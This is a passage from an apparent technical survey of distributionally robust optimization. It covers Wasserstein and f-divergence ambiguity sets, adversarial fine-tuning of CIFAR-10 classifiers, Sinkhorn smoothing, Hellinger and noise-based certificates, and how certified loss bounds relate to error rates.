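| Distributional, cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| Distributional, DLR | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Distributional, ReDLR | 45.5% | 61.7% |

The order-2 ball contains every distribution that a pointwise adversary with the same budget can produce, so the lowest accuracy over the ball cannot be higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack. The searches that gave 61.3%, 79.0% and 78.7% therefore failed. The ReDLR search did much better, but the experiment does not show how far its result is from the true worst case.

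Pointwise robustness was also a poor guide to distributional robustness. Two 2021 networks, one by Rebuffi and colleagues and one by Gowal and colleagues, had almost the same accuracy under pointwise attack at 8/255 (66.6% and 66.1%), but their accuracy under the distributional attack was 48.0% and 59.3%.

### Accuracy estimates without an attack

Bai and colleagues also use the expansion to estimate accuracy without searching for perturbations. Let C be the average loss on correctly classified images and W the average loss on misclassified ones. Turning a typical correct image into a typical misclassified one raises the loss by W − C, so a limited increase in the average loss should allow only a limited number of new mistakes:

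loss of accuracy ≤ (worst-case loss − average loss) / (W − C) + o(ε).

Suppose a network classifies 90% of images correctly, with C = 0.2 and W = 2.2. If the expansion gives an increase in loss of 0.3, the estimated accuracy falls by 15 percentage points, to 75%.

Here too, the error term is controlled only as the radius shrinks. The theorem also assumes that, for every distribution in the ball, the correctly classified images as a group stay within a distance o(ε) of where they started, and that the misclassified ones do too. Bai and colleagues describe this as requiring the classes to be well separated, but the condition as printed is much stronger. Shifting every image by ε in the same direction can leave all classifications unchanged, yet it violates the condition because both groups move by ε. The simple argument about new mistakes also fails near the decision boundary, where an image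 can become misclassified with hardly any increase in loss.

In the experiments, the estimates were reliable for small budgets, but at 8/255 some networks had an estimated lower bound above their measured accuracy under AutoAttack. The attack had reduced accuracy below those estimates, so they were not valid lower bounds. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the linear approximation, which underestimates the loss at that radius.

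One proposal is to replace the linear estimate of the worst-case loss with the loss that a 5-step or 50-step attack reaches. The 50-step attack takes ten times as long as the 5-step one. It usually finds a higher loss and so gives a more cautious estimate, but it can still miss the worst case.

The method's advantage is speed. For a batch of 100 images, AutoAttack took between 175 and 2,369 seconds, depending on the architecture, while the estimates took between 0.17 and 1.46 seconds. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing many networks or monitoring one during training.

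### Fine-tuning against distributional attacks

The 2023 paper proposes two training methods based on the expansion but does not test them. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) develops and tests a training method that uses the distributional attack. The method builds on TRADES, a pointwise method by Zhang and colleagues, which minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple β of the largest disagreement between the network's predictions for an image and for a perturbed version of it. The 2025 method replaces the pointwise limit on the perturbations with an order-2 Wasserstein ball.

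Each training step uses two losses. The attack takes 20 steps on the ReDLR loss so that it doesn't use its budget on images that are already misclassified. The network is then trained on cross-entropy, because ReDLR is flat for misclassified images, which the network most needs to correct.

A shared budget is awkward for training in batches, because the right perturbation for one image depends on the gradients of all the others. Bai and colleagues give each batch the radius

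ε_B = ε Υ_B / Υ,

where Υ_B comes from the batch and Υ from a random 10% of the training images. Batches with larger gradients get more of the budget, and the squares of the radii average to about ε² if the network stays fixed. The attack within batches was weaker than the full distributional attack by 0.03 to 7.3 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the network.

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10, using 40,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. All five were WideResNets, a type of convolutional network, and were relatively small because computing power was limited. Training lasted at most 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with β = 6 and a radius of 8/255. The table gives the best result for each network, showing percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

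| Starting network and its extra training data | Unaltered images | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (2019), none | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| Chen and Lee (2024), none | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020), external photographs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| Cui and colleagues (2023), 20 million synthetic images | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
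| Wang and colleagues (2023), 20 million synthetic images | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

Accuracy under the distributional attack rose for all five networks, most for the two trained only on CIFAR-10. The other three, which had been trained with extra data, became less accurate under pointwise attack, and all five lost some accuracy on unaltered images. Bai and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on the small original dataset undoes part of the benefit of the extra data. They suggest training from scratch on a combined pointwise and distributional objective, which would take far more computation.

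The results were sensitive to the settings. Retraining only the last layer worked best for the two networks with synthetic data, but it made the TRADES network less robust. When Bai and colleagues retrained all the layers of the Cui network at the higher of two learning rates, its accuracy under distributional attack fell to about 19%.

The gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. The comparison is with the starting networks, not with networks given 20 more epochs of pointwise training, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. The tests also used the same kind of attack as the training, and a different attack might find weaknesses that this one misses. The fine-tuned networks have no certificate. One could compute a Lipschitz bound for them, but multiplying the norms of so many layers would probably make it very loose.

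Scaling up would require a way to set the budget with less computation. Ten per cent of the training images is 4,000 here, but would be 2 million per batch with 20 million synthetic images. Bai and colleagues expect to need smaller samples. The precision of such an estimate depends mainly on the number of images sampled, not their share of the dataset, so a few thousand might still be enough.

### Replacing the maximum with a log-average

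Entropic smoothing avoids the search for a single worst perturbation. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, charge the adversary for concentrating probability as well as for moving it. They choose a reference distribution ν over the inputs and define the cost of a transport plan M as

E_M[c] + η · KL(M ‖ Pn ⊗ ν).

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far M is from a plan that sends every data point to a random destination drawn from ν, and η sets the term's weight. The Sinkhorn distance is the minimum of the whole expression over all plans. A Sinkhorn ball contains the distributions whose Sinkhorn distance from the sample is at most ρ.

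As with the Wasserstein ball, duality replaces the budget with a penalty γ and separates the data points. For each data point z0, the adversary now chooses a distribution of destinations M_0 to maximise

E[h(z)] − γη · KL(M_0 ‖ ν), where h(z) = ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z0).

This problem has an exact solution for any loss. Let M\* be the distribution whose density relative to ν is proportional to e^(h(z)/(γη)). Substituting it into the objective gives

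γη · log E_ν[e^(h(z)/(γη))] − γη · KL(M_0 ‖ M\*).

The first term does not depend on M_0, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when M_0 = M\*. A log-average of exponentials therefore replaces the maximum of h. Liu, Khan and colleagues use the same expression to smooth the inner problem. As η falls to zero, this expression approaches the maximum of h over the inputs that ν covers.

Smoothing can miss narrow peaks. Suppose ν is uniform over 100 inputs, h is 1 at one of them and 0 at the rest, and γη = 0.1. The log-average is 0.54, about half the true maximum. With a million inputs and a single peak, it is 0.002. In general, if h is within s of its maximum on a set that has probability q under ν, the log-average is too low by at most

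s + γη · log(1/q).

This controls the smoothing error only if q is known. A peak that takes up a tenth of the range in each of six coordinates has a q of one in a million, and images have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Adding the error to the log-average would give a valid bound on the surrogate, but proving a lower limit on q requires knowing how fast the loss can fall away from a peak whose location is unknown.

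### What smoothing does to the ambiguity set

The worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball around n data points can be concentrated on at most n + 1 points, while the worst distribution in a Sinkhorn ball is spread over every input that ν covers. Wang and colleagues consider the spread-out distribution more realistic when the true distribution is continuous.

The change also affects the centre of the ball. If ν is continuous, a distribution concentrated on the data points has infinite entropy cost, so the ball does not contain the observed sample at any radius. For example, with one data point at 0, cost z²/2, η = 0.1 and a standard normal ν, the ball is empty when its radius is below about 0.12. At about 0.12 it contains only the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.30. Larger radii let the adversary reweight this blurred version of the data point.

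For larger samples, smoothing also first replaces each data point with a small cloud, and the adversary then shifts probability within the clouds, subject to a Kullback–Leibler budget that the clouds share. Wang and colleagues choose η by cross-validation in their experiments, so the shape of the ambiguity set depends partly on which value gives good test results.

If ν is a probability distribution, the entropy term is never negative, so the Sinkhorn ball lies inside the Wasserstein ball of the same radius ρ and its worst-case loss is no larger. If the average over ν is exact, the smoothed dual value is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss over the Sinkhorn ball, but not over the Wasserstein ball. Wang and colleagues also allow reference measures that are not probability distributions, such as ordinary volume. The entropy term can then be negative, and neither ball has to contain the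 other.

### Convergence for nonconvex losses

The log-average is an expectation inside a logarithm, which makes unbiased stochastic gradients hard to obtain. Estimates from a few random perturbations are biased downwards, because the logarithm of a sample mean is on average lower than the logarithm of the true mean. Wang and colleagues balance this bias against the variance of the estimates. Their method finds a solution within δ of the optimum from about 1/δ² samples, up to logarithmic factors. But Yang, Zhou and Lu (2025) point out in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the proof assumes a bounded, convex loss, which excludes deep networks.

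Yang, Zhou and Lu fix the penalty γ and treat losses that are nonconvex and possibly unbounded. For the Kullback–Leibler case, they use a formula that removes the logarithm:

γη · log E_ν[e^(h/(γη))] = min over a of { γη · E_ν[e^((h − a)/(γη))] − γη + a }.

The best a is the log-average. For a fixed a, the expectation is no longer inside a logarithm, so random draws give unbiased gradients. Each data point needs its own a, so an inner loop of stochastic gradient steps approximates it before the outer loop updates θ. Yang and colleagues prove that the number of steps and samples grows polynomially with the required accuracy and does not depend on the size of the dataset or the number of parameters. Their method avoids second derivatives and the elaborate sampling schemes of earlier methods, which would require many passes through a large network at each step.

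Such a result bounds the error in optimising the smoothed objective, but not the distance between that objective and the Wasserstein worst case. When γ is fixed in advance, the method also does not enforce a chosen radius.

Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead draws samples from the worst-case distribution itself. This yields both the robust decision and the perturbed data, which are useful for stress tests. The density proportional to e^(h/(γη)) has a peak wherever h does. If h is strongly concave, there is only one peak, but otherwise a sampler that moves in small steps can stay near one peak for a long time, much like gradient ascent.

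### Heuristic searches for the worst perturbation

The most common approximation is to solve the original inner problem imperfectly. In fixed-penalty training, this happens whenever γ is below the concavity threshold or the network uses ReLU units. The computed surrogate may then be too low by an unknown amount.

Many established methods of adversarial training use the same kind of search. Bui and colleagues unified several of them in one framework in 2022. As Bai and colleagues restate it, the adversary chooses a transport plan within the Wasserstein ball to maximise the average of a function J(x, y, x', y'), which can depend on both the original and the perturbed example. If J is the ordinary loss at the perturbed example and p = ∞, the result is pointwise adversarial training. The TRADES objective is another case, and a finite p gives distributional versions.

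The framework shows what these methods have in common, but it does not make the maximisation easier, because J minus the transport penalty is generally not concave for a deep network. Even an exact solution may certify something other than the loss against the true label. In TRADES, J compares the network's predictions with each other, so an upper bound on J is not automatically an upper bound on that loss.

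Restarting the search from several random inputs helps, but less and less as the dimension grows. For the loss sin z + 0.2z at γ = 0.02, small-step ascent reaches the highest peak from about 16% of the starting points between −20 and 20, so ten random starts have about an 83% chance of finding it. If the loss is a sum of ten such terms, each with its own coordinate, a start has to be in the right range for all ten, and the chance of that is about one in 90 million.

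A neural network can also learn to produce the perturbations. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* trains a generator as the adversary, alternating between updating the generator and updating the decision. The proof that the two converge together requires the loss to be convex in the decision, so it does not apply when the model being trained is a deep network. The generator can find only distributions that its architecture can represent, which adds another source of error to the search.

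One can still certify some networks after heuristic training. For a smooth network, one can recompute the surrogates at a penalty above a proven curvature limit. For a small ReLU network, one can use a semidefinite relaxation.

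## Bounds for distributions that reweight the data

The search over inputs made the earlier bounds either hard to compute or loose. In an f-divergence ball around the sample, the adversary can change only the probabilities of the observed data points, so there is nothing to search. For a fixed model, the losses on the n data points are known numbers ℓ_1, …, ℓ_n, and the adversary chooses weights q_1, …, q_n to maximise

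q_1ℓ_1 + … + q_nℓ_n.

The weights must be non-negative, add up to 1 and stay within the divergence budget. These constraints define a convex set and the objective is linear in the weights, so the problem is convex for any model, including a deep ReLU network. The weights only multiply losses that the model has already computed. The worst-case loss over the divergence ball is therefore easy to compute exactly.

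### Three limits on the weights

The simplest rule caps each weight at 1/α times its original value. The adversary then puts as much weight as allowed on the largest losses, so the worst-case loss is the average of the largest fraction α of the losses, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Suppose the losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.40, and each weight can at most double (α = ½). The adversary puts half of the weight on 0.3 and half on 1.0, which gives 0.65. The dual formula, which Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) use in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives the same answer:

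worst-case loss = min over η of { η + (1/(αn)) · [max(0, ℓ_1 − η) + … + max(0, ℓ_n − η)] }.

The best η is a threshold between the worst losses and the rest. Here any η from 0.2 to 0.3 is optimal, and η = 0.3 gives 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.65.

This rule also protects groups that nobody has labelled. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, the adversary can shift all the weight to it without raising any example's weight by more than a factor of 1/α. With α = 0.1, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the average loss of every group that contains at least a tenth of the sample. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) has a similar motivation, namely that models with good average performance often do badly on under-represented groups.

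For a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius ρ, the dual uses the log-average from the previous section, now taken over the observed losses:

worst-case loss = inf over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ · log( average of e^(ℓ_i/λ) ) }.

Here λ is the penalty per unit of divergence, and the worst weights are proportional to e^(ℓ_i/λ). For a χ² ball, the worst-case loss is at most

average loss + √(ρ · variance of the losses),

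and this bound is exact if the weights that produce it are all non-negative. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use this connection to train models whose losses have a low variance. Adding the variance itself to the training objective can make a convex problem non-convex, whereas the worst-case loss stays convex in θ if the loss is.

The next table applies all three limits to the four losses. Each radius is just large enough to allow the weights 0, 0, ½ and ½.

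| Limit on the weights | Weight on the largest loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight at most doubles | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| χ²-divergence at most 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence at most log 2 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The two divergences limit only an average over the data points, so the adversary can more than triple one weight under the Kullback–Leibler limit.

### Training with convex losses

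If the loss is convex in θ, the dual objective is jointly convex in θ and the extra variables η and λ. Training is then an ordinary minimisation problem with one or two more unknowns. Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed solving it by stochastic gradient descent, according to *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018).

With a fixed radius, however, the dual divides the losses by λ, and the gradients become unstable as λ approaches zero. To avoid this, Namkoong and Duchi alternated gradient steps in θ with steps in the weights. Levy and colleagues report that, for a χ² ball and N data points, this method takes on the order of (1 + ρN)/ε² gradient evaluations to come within ε of the optimum. That is the best possible rate when ρ is below about 1/N. When ρ is 1 or more, it is no better than going through the whole dataset at every step,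 which takes about N/ε² evaluations. In later work, Namkoong and Duchi computed the worst χ² weights directly, which requires only a bisection search for one number.

Large datasets call for small random batches, but the worst-case loss computed on a batch is too low on average. If each batch contains a single example, the adversary has nothing to reweight, so the average over batches is the ordinary mean, 0.40 in the example above. With random batches of two and weights that can double, the adversary puts all the weight on the larger loss, and the average rises to 0.575, still below the true value of 0.65.

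Levy and colleagues prove that for CVaR this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn), where n is now the batch size. They also construct a gradient estimate that usually draws a small batch and occasionally a large one to correct the bias. For convex, bounded losses that change with θ at a limited rate, the number of gradient evaluations then depends on neither the size of the dataset nor the number of parameters:

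| Objective | Gradient evaluations, up to constants and logarithms | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | 1/(αε²) | 1/(αε²) |
| χ² with a fixed penalty λ | 1/(λε²) | 1/(λε²) |
| χ² with a fixed radius ρ | ρ/ε³ | at least ρ/ε² |

They trained linear models on digits and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that use the full dataset at each step. The bias was already negligible with batches of 10. Simple batches of a well-chosen size worked better than the noisier corrected estimate.

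### Training with non-convex losses

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, drop the assumption of convexity. They fix λ and minimise

η + λ · average of f\*((ℓ(θ; Z_i) − η)/λ)

over θ and η together, where f\*(t) is the largest value of st − f(s) over all s. The minimum over η is exactly the largest expected loss minus λ times the divergence.

This objective can curve much more sharply than the loss itself. With a χ² penalty, f\* squares large losses, so if the loss grows like θ², the objective grows like θ⁴. Its curvature and gradient noise are then unbounded, and the usual analysis of stochastic gradient descent fails. Jin and colleagues show that both can still be bounded in terms of the gradient's size. Their method averages recent gradients and divides the average by its length, so a very large gradient cannot cause a very large step.

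The method provably brings the gradient of the robust objective below ε in O(1/ε⁴) gradient evaluations, the same rate as for ordinary training with smooth non-convex losses. The proof requires the loss to be smooth and Lipschitz in θ, with bounded variance across the data, and f\* to be smooth. The last condition excludes the pure Kullback–Leibler penalty, for which f\*(t) = e^t − 1 has unbounded curvature. It also excludes CVaR, where f\* has a kink, so a smoothed version of CVaR is used instead.

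The method is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, because the problem remains non-convex in θ after reweighting. Fixing λ also does not specify the radius, just as fixing the transport penalty does not. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) addresses the problem with a fixed radius.

After training, one can compute the worst-case loss over reweightings of a test set exactly. Hoeffding's inequality extends this to a bound for the population, because the CVaR formula is an ordinary average when η is fixed. For losses between 0 and 1, α = ½ and 10,000 test examples, adding about 0.03 to the test-set value gives a bound that holds with 99% confidence, provided that those examples played no part in choosing the model or η. The bound certifies the model against reweightings of the population, but not against inputs that the population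 never produces.

### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

A classifier with a low worst-case loss does not necessarily make fewer mistakes after a shift. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) examines the error rate using the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Its first theorem shows that ranking classifiers by their worst-case error rate gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case error rate is below 100%.

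The adversary shifts weight from correct predictions to mistakes, and the error rate it can reach depends only on the total probability of the mistakes. If it can at most double each weight, an error rate of 10% becomes 20%, and 8% becomes 16%. Suppose the 10% classifier's mistakes are spread evenly across the population, while the 8% classifier's mistakes are all in one group that makes up a tenth of the population. The second classifier does better on the robust criterion, even though it is wrong about 80% of that group. If the group's share doubled, the second classifier's error rate would rise to 16% and the first one's would stay at 10%.

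Training normally replaces the 0-1 loss with a smoother one, and Hu and colleagues prove two results for this case. The first assumes that the learner knows the true distribution and can choose any function, that f is differentiable, and that the loss is a standard one such as the logistic, hinge or cross-entropy loss. Robust training then gives the same classifier as ordinary training, which picks the most probable label under the training distribution, at least for the inputs to which the worst-case distribution gives weight.

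The second result covers finite data and limited models, including deep networks with a single output. Every stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. For example, the Kullback–Leibler weights multiply each gradient by e^(ℓ/λ), as would training on the loss λe^(ℓ/λ). If ℓ is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−M)) and λ = 1, the steeper loss is 1 + e^(−M). Up to a constant, this is the exponential loss, an established alternative that is more sensitive to outliers.

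Despite this second result, the two methods can give different classifiers, because a limited model can learn a different decision boundary under a steeper loss. Robust training can also still be useful for regression, where the training loss is often the one that matters in use. In both cases, though, a few mislabelled examples can dominate the training.

Hu and colleagues propose restricting the adversary to reweighting whole groups, such as classes, so that all members of a group get the same factor. They compared the methods using linear models and a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5. Each cell of the table below gives the percentage error on unshifted data, then the worst-case error when the class proportions shift.

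| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting single examples | Reweighting classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| Letter | 14.3 / 36.6 | 15.2 / 34.7 | 19.3 / 22.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |
| MNIST | 10.0 / 14.4 | 11.5 / 15.9 | 12.7 / 13.8 |

Reweighting single examples helped little or not at all, and it clearly hurt on Satimage. Reweighting classes helped a great deal on Adult and Letter and slightly on MNIST, but it raised the error on unshifted data every time. It also requires knowing in advance which groups might grow or shrink.

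### Certificates from the mean and variance of the loss

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the worst-case loss of a model using only the mean and variance of its loss. They measure shifts by the Hellinger distance H, where

H(P, Q)² = 1 − sum over z of √(P(z)Q(z)),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

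Let the loss lie between 0 and M, with mean m and variance V under the original distribution P. For a ball of Hellinger radius r around P, let a = 1 − r². Their bound, slightly rearranged, is

worst-case loss ≤ M − (M − m) · [a − √(1 − a²) · √V/(M − m)]².

It holds as long as the expression in square brackets is not negative, which limits the radius.

The proof represents each distribution as a vector of length 1 whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. The Hellinger distance between P and Q determines the angle between their vectors. Multiplying P's vector by the loss, coordinate by coordinate, gives a third vector whose length and angle to P's vector depend only on m and V. The angles between three vectors constrain one another, which limits how large the average loss under Q can be. The argument does not depend on how the model computes its output, so the loss need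 not be smooth or even continuous.

For the error rate, M = 1 and V = m(1 − m). A classifier with an error rate of 10% then has the following bounds:

| Hellinger radius | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 46.4% |
| 0.5 | 74.8% |

These bounds are exact, because an adversary can reach them by giving more weight to the examples the classifier gets wrong and less to the rest. They therefore rank classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, which is consistent with the first theorem of Hu and colleagues.

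A radius of 0.1 allows a moderate shift. For example, the proportions of two equally common classes can change to about 64% and 36%. Unlike the balls used for training, this one also contains distributions with new inputs, but at this radius such inputs can make up only about 2% of the data. The bound depends on M because the model's loss on new inputs is unknown. For the four losses from the start of this section, treated as the whole population, the bound at r = 0.1 is 0.51 if M = 1 and 0.69 if M = 10.

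The ball has to be centered on the population distribution, because any continuous distribution is at distance 1 from a finite sample. Weber and colleagues therefore replace m and the standard deviation √V with upper confidence limits. Their printed formula reduces to the sample average at radius zero, which shows that it omits part of the correction to the mean. Inserting the confidence limits directly into the theorem avoids this problem. With 10,000 test examples and 99% confidence, the bound rises from 20.0% to 22.4%.

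Because the method only needs the losses, they could apply it to much larger models than the Wasserstein certificates had reached. They certified an EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, and the language models BERT and DeBERTa on Yelp reviews and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They also drew 100,000 random changes to the class proportions of CIFAR-10 and Yelp. The bounds held, but there was a clear gap between them and the observed results, partly because random changes rarely produce the worst case.

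The bound was much tighter on a version of MNIST in which colour identifies the class in the training data and the colours are reversed in the test data. A classifier that relies entirely on colour makes no mistakes on the original data and is always wrong on the reversed data. If a tenth of the images have reversed colours, the Hellinger distance is 0.23 and the bound is 10%, which equals the true error rate.

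Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger bound with two Wasserstein bounds, the certificate of Sinha and colleagues and a Lipschitz bound, on a synthetic task with small ELU networks. The Wasserstein bounds became loose as the networks grew, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed. But the test included only one shift, which moved all the data by the same vector, and the data were normally distributed, so the original and shifted distributions overlapped. A Wasserstein ball also covers many shifts that a Hellinger ball of the corresponding size leaves out.

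Using the certificate requires knowing how far the real data have shifted. This distance is easy to calculate if only the class proportions change and the new proportions are known. When the inputs change, it has to be estimated from samples, which Weber and colleagues describe as "largely an open problem". The distance is also of no use when every image is edited slightly, because the edited images may not overlap with the originals at all, and the Hellinger distance is then 1 however small the edits are.

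### Certificates from random noise

Adding noise to the inputs makes such distributions overlap. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, certify a randomised classifier, which adds fresh noise to each input before passing it to the network. With normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, they prove that

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − ψ(ε), where ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2 σ)),

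for every shift within an order-1 Wasserstein distance of ε that leaves the labels unchanged. Here erf is the error function, which is closely related to the normal distribution.

The proof first compares two inputs a distance d apart. Once noise is added, the total variation distance between their distributions is ψ(d), so for any network, the probability of a correct answer differs by at most ψ(d) between them. The noise thus limits how quickly this probability can change with the input, to about 0.4/σ per unit of distance. Because ψ is concave, the rest of the proof is the same as for Chu's concave certificate.

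A shift of a quarter of σ therefore lowers accuracy by at most 9.9 percentage points, and a shift of σ by at most 38.3. More noise reduces the maximum loss for the same shift but usually lowers accuracy on the unshifted data. The certificate needs only one noisy copy of each test example because it bounds average accuracy rather than certifying individual predictions. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, computing it from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds.

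Kumar and colleagues also measure changes in colour, hue, or brightness and saturation by the parameters of the transformation instead of by the distance between pixels, and add the noise to those parameters. A change in colour balance can then count as small even if it alters every pixel a great deal. The method requires that applying two such changes in a row has the same effect as applying one change with their parameters added together.

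For hue shifts and colour shifts, the noise removes all information about the shift, so the certified accuracy is the same at every radius. Randomly rotating all hues makes an image and its hue-shifted version indistinguishable, and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 87.9%. For colour shifts, picking one of the three colour channels at random and rescaling it gave 87.1%. These figures hold only for shifts that use only the specified transformation, because any other change is assigned an infinite distance.

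The same inequality also applies in reverse to "unlearnable" datasets, whose publishers alter the images slightly so that models trained on them fail on clean ones. If the alterations are small, a randomised classifier cannot be much less accurate on clean images than on altered images held out from training. Kumar and colleagues used this to certify a minimum accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, though the noise substantially reduced overall accuracy. They leave shifts such as changes in weather or facial expression to future work, because nobody has a simple formula for the distance between images that differ in these ways.

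## What a bound on loss says about accuracy

Kumar and colleagues certify accuracy, but most of the certificates described so far bound a training loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right class. Users care more about how often the classifier is wrong, which can stay the same while the loss changes. For example, doubling all of a classifier's raw scores changes its cross-entropy but none of its predictions. With two classes, the loss at a margin of 2 falls from 0.127 to 0.018, and the loss at a margin of −2 rises from 2.13 to 4.02.

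### When the two rankings agree

Suppose someone has two models and picks the one with the lower worst-case loss. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Le and colleagues work out when this is sure to be the model with the lower worst-case error rate, for an adversary who can change inputs but not labels. The two rankings agree for every pair of models, every dataset and every radius exactly when the loss has the form

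ℓ = b_y + a · (1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right), with a > 0.

The offset b_y may depend on the label y, but a must be the same for every label. The theorem covers every order p from 1 to ∞, and it still holds if the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are.

A loss of this form works because the adversary can't change the labels. The average offset is therefore the same for both models and for every distribution in the ball, so the worst-case loss is a constant plus *a* times the worst-case error.

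To show that no other loss works, Le and colleagues construct a counterexample for each way of departing from the formula. One departure is to let the loss vary among correct predictions, as cross-entropy does. Suppose there are two classes, and one model gives the right class a probability of 0.99 on 95% of the data and 0.49 on the rest. It is wrong 5% of the time, and its average loss is 0.045. Another model gives the right class a probability of 0.51 everywhere and is never wrong, but its average loss is 0.673. Similar counterexamples arise when some mistakes have a higher loss than others, because a model can then lower its average loss by making many mild mistakes instead of a few severe ones. To extend these examples, which involve no adversary, to a Wasserstein ball, Le and colleagues place the data points so far apart that an adversary can hardly affect the comparison.

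A loss that meets the condition takes only two values for each label. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent cannot train a model on this loss.

### A lower loss with far more errors

One model can have a lower worst-case loss than another but a far higher worst-case error. Le and colleagues prove this for cross-entropy, the hinge loss and several other common losses. At any radius, there are a dataset and two models such that one model has a worst-case error of zero, while the other has a worst-case error as close to 100% as desired but a lower worst-case loss.

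The construction for p = 1 uses ten classes, a single data point at 0 and a radius of 0.95. Model A gives the right class a probability of 0.99 everywhere except at the input 1, where it gives the right class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The adversary can move 95% of the probability to that input, so the worst-case error is 95%. The worst-case loss is 0.95 × 0.713 + 0.05 × 0.010 = 0.678.

Model B ignores its input and always assigns probability 0.11 to the right class and about 0.099 to each of the other nine. It is never wrong, because the dataset has only one label, which the adversary can't change, but its loss is always 2.21, more than three times that of model A. When p = ∞, the adversary cannot split a data point, so the proof uses two data points and puts only one within reach of the bad input.

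No one would train either model, so Le and colleagues also compared real networks. They tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and eight other networks from RobustBench, and allowed a pixel change of 8 out of 255 brightness levels. On the test set, the ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 12.9% for p = 1, 25.2% for p = 2 and 58.5% for p = ∞. One of the other eight networks had both higher accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at all three orders.

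Le and colleagues then chose one unaltered test image for each of the eight pairs and used it as the whole dataset. In every pair, the network with the lower cross-entropy had an error of 100% and the other had an error of 0%. The correct network must have given the right class a probability below ½ and spread the rest over several classes. Le and colleagues selected these images to show the effect, so the eight pairs do not indicate how common it is. They also computed each worst case over a finite set of altered images, so the true worst cases over the whole ball might rank the networks differently.

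### From a certified loss to an error rate

A certificate on cross-entropy still limits the errors of the model it belongs to. If a classifier gets an input wrong, some other class has at least as high a probability as the right one, so the right class has at most ½. The cross-entropy at that input is therefore at least log 2, or about 0.693. It is never negative at the other inputs, so for every distribution in the ambiguity set the error rate is at most the expected cross-entropy divided by log 2. Hence

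worst-case error ≤ worst-case cross-entropy / log 2.

A certified cross-entropy of 0.2 limits the worst-case error rate to about 29%, and one of 0.05 limits it to about 7%. A certificate of 0.693 or more does not limit the error rate. The argument holds for any ambiguity set, including f-divergence balls.

This is compatible with the theorems of Le and colleagues, which concern the order of two models. The conversion gives 98% for model A above, close to the true 95%. It gives no limit for model B, although that model is never wrong.

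The conversion can be loose even for a simple model. The linear classifier from the discussion of logistic regression had θ = (3, 4), a single data point with a margin of 2, and an order-1 ball of radius 0.1. Its worst-case logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, was 0.627, so the conversion bounds the error at 90%, while the true worst-case error is 25%. The data point lies 2/5 = 0.4 from the decision boundary, and the radius allows an average movement of 0.1, which is enough to move a quarter of the probability that far.

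Rescaling the scores can tighten the bound, because a certificate for a rescaled classifier also limits the errors of the original one. The best scale here lowers the worst-case logistic loss to 0.562 and the error bound to 81%. The hinge loss gives a tighter bound. It is at least 1 for every mistake, so its worst-case value is a bound on the error. Halving θ reduces the margin to 1, where the hinge loss is 0, and the worst-case hinge loss is then 0 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, which equals the true worst-case error. The logistic loss cannot match this because it stays positive for correct predictions.

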